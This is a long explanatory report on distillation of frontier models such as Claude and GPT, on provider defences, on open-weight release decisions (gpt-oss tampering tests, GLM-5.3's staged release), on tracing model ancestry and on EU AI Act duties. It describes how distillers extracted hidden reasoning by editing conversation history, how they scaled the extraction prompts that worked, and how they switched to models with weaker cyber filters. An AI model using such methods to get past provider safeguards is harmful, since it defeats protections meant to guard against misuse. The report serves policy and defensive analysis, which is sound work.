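OpenAI made its accusation on 30 September. It had noticed suspicious activity on 1 July, which grew until 24 and 25 July, when about 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the same pattern. OpenAI said that by 28 July it had counted 15,000 suspicious users and stopped the operation completely. It believes that people working for Moonshot were behind a core part of the activity but is unsure whether all of it was connected. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in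 distillation attack* that OpenAI published no evidence for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI said it was withholding further information for security reasons.

### From exchanges to training tokens

An exchange count becomes more meaningful when converted into training data:

training tokens = exchanges × tokens per exchange × share kept for training.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written after Anthropic's February report, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would mean that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, which he helped to build, had a supervised fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and he thought ten times as much would have been quite reasonable.

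His estimate counts all the text as usable, which is generous. A coding agent usually resends the whole conversation with each request, so a count of every token includes the same text many times. Developers also throw out wrong and repetitive answers. The last column below uses much more cautious assumptions of 2,000 new tokens per exchange and only one exchange in ten kept. Both columns are in billions of tokens.

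| Campaign | Exchanges | 25,000 tokens each, all kept | 2,000 tokens each, a tenth kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 3.75 | 0.03 |
| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | 85 | 0.68 |
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | 325 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek, September report | 12.1 million | 303 | 2.4 |
| Moonshot, September report | 23 million | 575 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba, September report | 151 million | 3,775 | 30.2 |
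| OpenAI's case, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 0.4 | 0.003 |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, for comparison | | 20 | 20 |

The two sets of assumptions give results that differ by a factor of 125. Five of the seven campaigns produced more text than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set under the generous assumptions, but only Alibaba's did under the cautious ones. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing token counts.

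However, a student may need far fewer than 20 billion tokens. R1's six students learned from about 800,000 samples. Even if only a tenth of the exchanges were usable, MiniMax's February campaign and the three largest in September would each have produced more samples than that. The larger campaigns were therefore big enough to matter, if the answers were good and the companies used them well, but the prompts OpenAI counted on its two busiest days were too few.

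### How much of the models' quality comes from distillation?

The security agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort the companies put in but not how much their models improved. Anthropic's own experiments are more relevant evidence. It reports that distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent work, with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the gains were or how closely the experiments resembled the companies' training.

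Lambert doubts that distillation was crucial. In February he judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have a noticeable effect on its next model, though he thought the data collected by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve their models' later training. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer moves into a new field. His example is a physics test on which American models are far ahead. A first set of answers from a leading model would give a student model a start, but the developer would still have to produce and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement training. He expects distillation's contribution to keep shrinking because reinforcement training accounts for more of a model's final performance than it used to.

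Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and thinks Chinese progress would not slow much if access to American models ended. He points out that reinforcement training on checkable tasks uses the model's own attempts, so it doesn't need answers from a teacher model. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 this way from a base model, without any worked examples. The method worked but was less efficient than starting from examples. China also has plenty of experts who could write examples, and Beren suspects that companies there prefer distillation because it is much cheaper than paying people.

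Both men help build models that learn partly from other models' outputs, so they have some interest in defending the practice. They are right that distillation replaces only some stages of development, but their case has two weaknesses. First, distillation can also supply material for reinforcement training. Anthropic reports that Zhipu had Claude write tasks and tests as well as solutions, and that Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments. Lambert thinks that using another company's model to grade answers during reinforcement training gives little benefit, but his reply does not cover using one to write tasks. Second, his February estimate for DeepSeek predates the much larger count in September.

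The Alibaba case also contradicts one explanation of who distils. The investor Kevin Xu argued in his newsletter, Interconnected, that independent Chinese laboratories distil because they lack data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from the parent company's other businesses. Anthropic had not publicly accused any large company when he wrote. It has since named Alibaba, one of the largest, as the source of the biggest campaign it has measured, so a company with plenty of its own data apparently can still find Claude's answers useful.

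Distillation probably saved these companies time and money, particularly on coding and agent work, but it probably accounts for only part of their models' quality. Saving even a few months would matter, because the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best public closed ones on general ability. Nobody has published an experiment that measures distillation's effect by training two copies of a large model in the same way, except that one also learns from Claude's answers.

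### Account checks and traffic classifiers

A company's first defence is to refuse service to distillers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it can demand proof of identity when an account seems to operate from an unsupported country or to resell access. It has also tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers often posed as these customers. Some honest members of those groups may now have to hand over identity documents they would rather keep private, or wait for access they need for their work.

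Banning accounts one at a time does little to stop distillation. When Anthropic closed accounts, others took their place within hours, according to Just Security. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts and act against all of its accounts at once. It also shares what it finds with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

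Traffic classifiers look for patterns across many requests. A single request for help with code is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of near-identical ones from coordinated accounts are suspicious. The classifiers can wrongly flag honest customers whose work is also repetitive, such as a hospital summarising thousands of consultation notes.

Even an accurate classifier can flag mostly honest customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. A classifier that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 22,500 distillers and 99,750 honest customers. More than four in five of the flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers. These rates are invented, and Anthropic has not published the real ones, but if most flags are wrong, a flag is better grounds for an identity check than for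 an immediate ban.

The activity in OpenAI's case was also hard to detect because the suspicious users sent an average of only four prompts each on the two busiest days, far fewer than many ordinary customers send. A limit on each account would not have stopped them, so OpenAI had to recognise the pattern across thousands of accounts.

### Hidden reasoning and protected conversations

A reasoning trace is more useful for training a student model than a bare answer. Lambert thinks it is very hard to train on a closed model's data without its reasoning. Companies therefore hide the trace or show only a summary. According to Interconnects, Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, probably because it feared distillation.

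Showing only a summary of the model's reasoning also makes it harder for honest users, such as programmers, to find the step where the model misunderstood a task. Researchers lose material too. Some early research on training reasoning models used the traces that Gemini displayed at the time.

Hiding the reasoning has slowed distillers but not stopped them. One company tested more than 12,000 requests designed to obtain Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's defences blocked the vast majority, but the company then used the successful kinds on a larger scale. Defences can fail even if they block almost every attempt, because a distiller can repeat whatever works. OpenAI's hidden reasoning also leaked. OpenAI has since fixed the fault responsible and believes other companies' models have the same weakness.

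With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic began preventing new API customers from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning depends on, because distillers had used such changes to expose the reasoning. Many honest developers also edit conversations, to save money by cutting old material or to correct a mistake and let the model continue. New customers who do this now have to design their software differently. Anthropic has published no measurements of how much distillation the restriction prevents.

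Safeguards against other dangers can also hinder distillation, but protecting one model helps only a little if distillers can learn the same skill from another. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to learn cybersecurity skills from Fable, but gave up because Anthropic's filters on cyber requests spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered the safeguards there weaker. GLM-5.3 was still strong at cybersecurity. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by late September Anthropic was warning that it rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking.

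The surest defence is to restrict who can use the model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Lambert notes that companies could also close their APIs and offer their best models only inside their own products, but he doubts that any leading company would, since outside developers depend on the APIs. A company that did so would give up much of its business.

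### Altered answers and watermarks

A company that suspects distillation can also keep answering but make its answers less useful for training. The American agencies recommend subtly altering replies to suspected distillers. A customer flagged by mistake would receive altered answers without knowing it, and so would have no reason to appeal. For a hospital or an engineering firm, that could be much worse than an open refusal.

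*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes altering a model's choice of words so that a student learns less from them. The provider uses a stand-in student to estimate how much harm each possible next token would do in training. It then adds this estimate to the model's usual score for the token:

new score = z(x) / T + λ × Δ(x).

Here z(x) is the usual score for token x, T is the temperature, and Δ(x) estimates how much training on x would increase the student's error on a chosen set of problems. The constant λ sets the strength of the defence. If λ is 1 and two tokens would otherwise be equally likely, with Δ equal to 1 for the first and 0 for the second, the defence raises the first token's probability from 50% to 73%.

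A larger λ does more damage to the student, but it also makes the teacher's own answers worse by pushing it towards tokens it would not otherwise have chosen. In the paper's mathematics experiments, students learned less from these answers than from ordinary answers generated at a temperature high enough to make them equally inaccurate. The result is useful, but the models had at most 7 billion weights. A company using the method would also have to decide how much less accurate to make the answers its paying customers receive. The estimate of damage to the student also depends on the stand-in student being similar enough to the real one.

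Watermarks can reveal distillation but not prevent it. A common kind uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in two at each step and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but a student model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preferences. An ordinary model that chooses favoured tokens half the time would produce about 5,000 of them in 10,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 50 if the choices were independent. A suspected student that produced 5,200 would be four standard deviations above that, and an ordinary model would reach that count by chance in about one in 30,000 tests.

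*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) tested whether training on watermarked text can be detected in open-weight students. It found strong evidence of such training even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, and the result had a less than 1 in 100,000 probability of arising by chance. A watermark has little effect on honest users, since it mostly changes the choice between similar words. But a company can look for its traces only after a competitor has already trained a model on the answers.

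### Whether distillation should be stopped

Critics point out that the companies complaining about distillation also trained on other people's work without asking. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. Fortune (2026) puts this at around $3,000 per book for roughly 500,000 works. Beren similarly argues that American companies distil from human experts and Chinese companies from American models. This comparison is weaker than the one with books because the experts agree to the work and are paid for it.

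The criticism exposes a double standard, but distillers may still have done something wrong. If taking authors' books without permission was unfair, copying Claude hardly makes those authors better off. Some of what Anthropic describes, such as paying with stolen cards and forwarding customers' private data without telling them, would be objectionable no matter who had trained Claude or on what material.

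China's charge that American companies also distil Chinese models is true in at least one case. Thinking Machines Lab used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a July article in Fortune (2026). But Thinking Machines could do this lawfully because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors from using their models' answers this way.

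The word "distillation" is also used too broadly. Lambert has argued that the term "distillation attacks" confuses a standard training technique with the abuse of an API, according to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026), in *The Distillation Panic*. He fears this could lead to rules that harm American companies building on Chinese models. The White House has tried to separate the two. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July it backed open-weight models and legitimate distillation while accusing Moonshot of copying in secret.

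Anthropic objects to distillation largely on security grounds. It argues that distillation gives rival governments capable models without American safeguards and undermines the export controls meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. It also says its own experiments showed that a student model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the answers it learned from contained little about those subjects. That would be a good reason to protect a model's reasoning in general. But Anthropic has not published the experiments, and the security argument is weaker if distillation saves its rivals only a little time. Lambert thinks that limiting chip sales would have far more effect, and that stopping distributed access to an API is almost impossible.

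In July, Fable cost $50 per million output tokens and Kimi K3 cost $15, according to Fortune, so Anthropic would have a commercial reason to oppose distillation even if it posed no security risk.

Some American investors want more distillation, as long as it is lawful. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* observes that a Western company may learn from a Chinese open-weight model, even one allegedly distilled from Claude or GPT, but may not train directly on answers from Claude or GPT. In September, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called for an American distillation regime, according to TechCrunch. Sequoia invests in companies that would benefit from such a change, but the problem it describes is real, because the present rules mainly restrict the companies that obey them. A company that sold licences to distil its model could require the student model to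 undergo refusal training and safety tests. But it would also be helping to create a cheaper competitor, and licences would not stop a company already willing to use thousands of false accounts.

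## How can a developer decide whether to release weights, and trace them afterwards?

A developer that publishes weights has to make its most important safety decision before release, whereas a company with a closed model can keep improving its defences after launch, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they found distillers. The best available approach is to estimate what the most dangerous modified version of the model would add to what people can already do, and to delay or withhold the weights if it would add too much. Tracing the weights afterwards helps less, because a developer can find many of the altered copies that people share publicly but almost none of those they keep private, and it will often fail to recognise a model distilled from its own.

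### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it, adapted from how computer security specialists analyse threats.

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software. It tests the model on 100 known flaws in programs that hospitals use. With its safeguards removed, the model finds 58. Ordinary scanning tools find 20, the best existing open-weight model finds 50, and the best closed model finds 70. The figures are invented, but the assessment might go as follows:

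1. Threat: a small criminal gang uses the model to break into hospital computers and demand a ransom. "Cyberattacks" would be too vague, because finding flaws and writing malicious software, for example, call for separate analysis.
2. Existing risk: gangs already extort hospitals, and the best model they can download today finds half of the flaws.
3. Existing defences: hospitals install repairs and keep backups, and software makers pay people who report flaws to them.
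4. Added risk: the new model finds at least 8 flaws that the best open-weight model misses. The closed model finds more, but its provider might notice a gang using it. The developer should check how often that really happens, since searching for flaws is also legitimate work.
5. Ease of defence: software makers could use the new model to find and repair these flaws before the release, but some hospitals would install the repairs months late.
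6. Uncertainty and assumptions: a gang may be unable to turn a flaw into a working attack. The estimate also assumes that hospitals and software makers will have tools as good as the gang's.

The added risk here looks fairly small, and giving software makers a head start would reduce it further. But this estimate depends heavily on the baseline, since the new model finds 8 more flaws than the best open-weight model and 38 more than the scanning tools.

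The six steps also don't determine whether a developer should release the weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the steps include no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, or to account for the downsides of keeping a model closed. Releasing weights can benefit security. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, after safeguards prevented leading American models from helping.

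In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for making sexual images of real people without their consent. Photo-editing software could already produce such images, but people can tune an open model to depict a particular person, and anyone can then use the tuned copy without special skill. The judgement on software flaws was reasonable at the time, when they knew of no case of attackers using open models in this way. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers. Both assumptions need checking again for the models of late 2026.

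They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed the assessment. Those six could still be right about the danger, but they did not show that open models had increased it.

### How small increases accumulate

Suppose every developer releases a model only if it finds at most 10 more of the 100 flaws than the best open-weight model already available. Five releases in a row could each pass by adding 8, and together raise the number found from 50 to 90. In general, n releases that each add d raise a starting level b to b + nd, so limiting only d does not limit the total.

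A fixed ceiling would prevent this, and OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* recommends considering absolute as well as marginal risk for this reason. But a ceiling works only if developers share it. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in July 2025 that one company could freely publish, with very little testing, a model that another considered too dangerous to release. After that, the more cautious company would protect few people by holding back a similar model.

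Harm need not rise as fast as ability, because defences can improve between releases. By the fifth release, software makers might have repaired most of the original 100 flaws. The time between releases therefore matters as well as the size of each increase in ability.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most complete published example of a pre-release test is OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI examined how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model, and whether the modified model could do more than existing models. Before this, developers had usually reported how often their models, as released, refused harmful requests.

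The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they made versions of gpt-oss that almost never refused and were as capable in biology or cybersecurity as they could make them. They left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they considered the model far from a worrying level.

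They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety rules at which a model could, for instance, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Comparison | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| With o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the rest; about equal on average in outside tests | Worse on every test |
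| With open-weight models | Generally the best, mostly by small margins; 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 in outside tests | Not tested |
| With human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | No human baseline |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, provided the outside biology tests. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints from the researchers, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time.

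OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities available to the public but would not greatly advance them. It says this finding contributed to its decision to publish the weights. In making that decision, it also considered likely attackers and available safeguards.

The evidence that gpt-oss added little risk beyond existing open-weight models is stronger than the evidence about its absolute level of risk. OpenAI did not modify the rival models in the same way, so it probably underestimated their worst cases and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But OpenAI's training data were limited and its tools fairly simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous too. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. SecureBio's involvement made the test more credible, though OpenAI modified its own model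 and judged the result.

Few developers have followed this example. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.5. Only the gpt-oss report included tests under tampering. In March 2026 they still knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published such a test before release. Developers may have run tests without reporting them. The model card for Z.ai's August 2026 model, *GLM-5.3*, lists results on sixteen ability benchmarks but no test of a version with its safeguards removed.

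### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published a more general procedure for such decisions. Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where and under what oversight people will use the model.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, from criminals to careless users and faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability: the abilities that would make a particular kind of harm possible.
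- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example through digital security and checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

A release crosses the threshold when the combined dangers from the first three dimensions exceed what society can absorb. Whether a given model is acceptable to release could therefore change from year to year.

Tse and colleagues set the threshold for dangerous abilities lower for open weights than for closed models. A provider can assess a hosted model with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place, but it has to assess an open-weight model by what a skilled and well-funded group could get out of the weights. FAR.AI's safety-gap study multiplied accuracy on dangerous questions by compliance with dangerous requests. In an invented example, a hosted model that answers 80% of the questions correctly but complies with only 10% of the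 requests scores 0.08. An open-weight model that answers only 50% correctly but complies with 90% after modification scores 0.45, so by this measure it is more dangerous despite being less capable.

An open release also gives everyone access at once, from ordinary users to teams with resources like the developer's own. A developer that hosts the model instead can choose who uses it.

The framework then sorts models into three zones.

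| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even for versions that someone has modified to cause harm | Publish the weights with documentation and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Restrict access or release in stages, for example to vetted researchers or through an API |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and assess the model again |

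The yellow zone is the hardest to manage because most of the measures that make its risks tolerable no longer apply once the weights are public. Delaying release makes a yellow model safer only if something changes in the meantime. The delay is most useful if defenders spend it repairing vulnerable software, because those repairs would last after release, whereas users could still remove stronger refusals from the model.

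The framework has no numerical thresholds. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement across the four dimensions, so a developer that wants to publish has plenty of room to be optimistic about society's resilience. They also recommend lighter measures for models "well below" the best closed ones but don't say how far below. The leading open-weight model is about three months behind, so the phrase needs a definition. They are firmer about testing, treating worst-case tests under tampering as necessary before releasing weights and asking for new tests after any material change in training.

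### The staged release of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 shows why developers should test a model again after a new round of training. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Claude Fable 5 scored 78.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, slightly above both of those models.

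Z.ai writes in the model card that these abilities "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the surprise was how much better the model became at exploiting them.

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive attack features for these partners and trained the model to reject malicious requests. On the same day Z.ai opened a public record of 2,436 flaws that its GLM models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. It also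 offered to scan such projects for their maintainers. Axios reports that Z.ai admitted it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI worked with Z.ai on the framework, so he was not a neutral observer. Others thought the delay was not enough. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

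Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, eleven days into a planned two-week delay, according to *GLM-5.3*, a post by the Italian technology company noze. In the framework, Z.ai and Concordia AI write that the weights came out only after the safety evaluations and other preparations were complete. Z.ai's model card confirms the scores and the unexpected growth in ability, but it does not mention the delay, what the partners found or what Z.ai changed in response. Readers therefore can't judge whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

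The delay was better than publishing at once, though probably only modestly. Its most lasting benefit would be fixes for the flaws on Z.ai's public list, but eleven days is very little time for volunteers to fix a program and for its users to install the new version.

Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, apparently while it was still holding back the full model. Flash has 321 billion weights, compared with 753 billion for the full model. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times. Flash's cybersecurity scores would show how much its release undercut the delay, but the full model's card does not include them. A developer that holds back its best model should also test any smaller versions it plans to publish in the meantime.

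### Partial release

A longer stage between closed and open would give a developer more chance to learn how people use a model. Casper and colleagues describe several technical options, including split deployment, in which users run part of the model on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. Users get some of the benefits of local control, and the developer can still cut off access. But the two parts have to communicate for every token, which slows the model down, and an attacker can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to prevent this.

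A developer could also publish encrypted weights that work only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, far too few for a leading language model. The developer could instead tie the model to special secure hardware, which many users could not afford.

Even a well-run trial may not reveal the worst uses, because criminals who know that the weights will be released have good reason to wait for a copy they can run privately.

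### Inferring a model's ancestry

After release, a developer may need to work out whether another model was derived from its own, for example when someone uploads a model under a new name or a company sells one that behaves suspiciously like the developer's. The table gives a rough judgement of what the main methods can find.

| Method | Public fine-tuned copy | Private copy | Distilled student |
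|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Usually finds it, unless someone has disguised it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Watermark in the weights | Finds it if the mark survives the changes | Misses it, unless outsiders can send it questions | Probably misses it |
| Moderation by a hosting platform | Can remove it | Cannot reach it | Can remove a public one, if someone recognises the problem |
| Monitoring of public derivatives | Counts it if the uploader names the original | Misses it | Counts it only if the uploader names the teacher |

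Comparing weights works because fine-tuning usually changes them only a little. In a simplified case, imagine two models that developers trained separately from random starting weights, and take a matrix of 16,777,216 weights from each. If the weights are unrelated, their correlation will be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about

1 / √16,777,216 = 1 / 4,096 ≈ 0.00024.

Even a correlation of 0.01 would be about 41 standard deviations from zero, so it would almost never occur by chance. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by 1% of its overall size, in directions unrelated to the original weights, the correlation between the old and new weights is above 0.999. Real tests are more complicated, but Casper and colleagues report that researchers can test with little compute whether two models are independent, and have reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone.

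Distillation leaves no such trace, because the student may start from entirely different weights and its matrices may differ in size. Casper and colleagues mention a newer method that works without access to a model's weights and might help, but they still consider tracing distilled students a largely unsolved problem. When someone runs the teacher privately, its developer also lacks the request logs that help closed providers detect distillation.

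Merged models are hard to trace. If someone averages two fine-tuned versions of the same model, the result closely resembles both of them and the original, so similarity alone does not show how much each contributed. People can also deliberately disguise a model's origin, and existing methods mostly assume that nobody has tried.

Scale is the other obstacle. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million public models, so checking every pair would take about 2 trillion comparisons. Sorting the models by design first would remove most of these, but Casper and colleagues still expect charting such a platform to take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models are uploaded each day.

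Errors would also add up over many comparisons. Casper and colleagues give no general accuracy rate for these methods, but warn that any practical system must allow for false matches and missed ones. If a test wrongly matched unrelated models once in 10,000 comparisons, checking one new upload against 2 million models would produce about 200 false parents. To expect fewer than one false parent, the error rate would have to be below one in 2 million. A clear statistical result on unrelated weights could meet that standard, but results for merged or disguised models may not.

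### Watermarks in weights

A developer can prepare for later identification by marking the weights before release. One kind of watermark adds a secret pattern of tiny changes to them. If n is the number of marked weights, ε the size of each change and σ the typical size of a weight, the pattern stands out from chance by about

z = ε√n / σ

standard deviations. With 16,777,216 weights and changes a thousandth of the typical weight, z is about 4.1. An unmarked model would match that well only about once in 50,000 tests. Marking a hundred such matrices would raise z to about 41, so even very small changes can leave strong evidence. The formula assumes that later changes to the weights have nothing to do with the pattern.

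This kind of check needs the suspect model's weights. Another kind of watermark trains the model to respond in an unusual way to particular inputs. The developer can then test for those responses through an API, which could expose a company that secretly sells access to a modified copy.

Developers can watermark the text a model produces, but if the program that runs the model adds the mark, a user can switch it off. Developers can instead alter the weights so that the model produces marked text itself, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that this mark can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as quantisation, fine-tuning or merging. Some watermarks that mark the weights rather than the text are considerably more durable, though distillation or a combination of changes can still defeat them. Researchers have no standard test of how well watermarks survive realistic sequences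 of changes, such as quantisation followed by fine-tuning. None of the technical reports that Casper and colleagues examined mentioned watermarks or other ways of tracing a model.

### Hosting platforms and public derivatives

Identifying a harmful copy is useful only if someone can act on it. For public copies, that someone is usually a platform such as Hugging Face, which can remove the file, or a company that runs models for customers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a specialised hosting company knows which model it is serving, so developers could arrange monitoring with it. A general cloud company that only rents out machines may not know which models its customers run.

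Z.ai has tried to keep some influence over large hosts. noze reports that the GLM-5.3 licence requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before selling access to the model. This requirement covers the largest cloud companies but not smaller hosts, and it doesn't apply to Flash.

Moderation works best against models with a narrow and obvious purpose. Kapoor and colleagues think that stopping the spread of general image models that run on a phone or laptop is no longer feasible, but that platforms can and should remove versions tuned to make sexual images of particular people. Text models are harder to judge, because one that answers everything might help a novelist or a criminal. Casper and colleagues note that platforms already struggle to find models that break their rules, and that testing every model under tampering would take a lot of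 computing power. Restrictions on use also tend to disappear when people upload altered copies, according to Tse and colleagues.

Public listings give a developer some idea of what people are doing with its model. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* at one point showed 3 fine-tuned versions, 37 quantised ones and about 410,000 downloads in a month. The listings include only versions that someone chose to upload and link to the original. Companies or criminals who fine-tune the model on their own machines each add at most one download to these figures.

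Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence of how people misuse private copies. If people misuse a hosted model in a certain way, others are probably trying the same thing with similar downloaded models, and developers can warn each other about it. These warnings can help defenders prepare for that type of attack, but they don't identify who is running the private copies.

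## What do laws and contracts require of those who release, modify or distil models?

Modifying or distilling another developer's model often breaks no law. As of December 2026, most legal duties fall on the original developer, and the heavier ones apply only to very large models. People who modify a model have few legal duties unless they retrain it on an enormous scale. People who distil a model are constrained mainly by the teacher model's licence or terms of service, which courts have hardly tested in distillation cases.

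### Open models under the EU's AI Act

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Anyone who develops such a model and puts it on the European market counts as its provider. Since August 2025, providers have had to write technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

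Article 53 of the Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties if the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory. The licence must also let people use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it collects personal data in exchange for access, unless it collects the data only for security. A model under the MIT licence should qualify. GLM-5.3 probably doesn't, because its licence requires the largest companies to pass a Z.ai review before they sell access.

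The exemption does not apply to a model that poses systemic risk, meaning that it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below this threshold. The provider must then meet all four ordinary duties and also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Security measures protect little once anyone can download the weights, so testing before release matters most for an open model.

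The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect indicator of how dangerous it is. By DeepSeek's figures, training DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the threshold, yet R1 was among the strongest models of its time.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on who counts as a provider. Someone who modifies a model counts as one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

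Suppose the hospital from the earlier example tunes a model with 30 billion weights, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the computation is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

That gives 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations for the original model, so the threshold is 9 × 10²³. The hospital has 30,000 examples of 6,000 tokens each and trains the model on them three times, for a total of 540 million tokens. The table compares the hospital with a company that trains the same model on a large collection of Portuguese text.

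| Modification | Tokens | Operations | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's clinical notes | 540 million | 9.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.004% |
| Company's Portuguese text | 300 billion | 5.4 × 10²² | 2% |
| Threshold | 5 trillion | 9 × 10²³ | 33.3% |

The hospital would have to do more than 9,000 times as much training to become a provider. It still has duties under privacy law for patients' data, and perhaps under medical device rules for the finished product.

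The Portuguese company's position depends on what the original developer has disclosed. If a modifier doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²) for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The company used more than 3.3 × 10²² operations, so it would be a provider if the developer had kept its training data and budget secret, but not if the developer had published them. As a provider, it would have duties only for the modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), so it would document its Portuguese text and leave the rest to the original developer.

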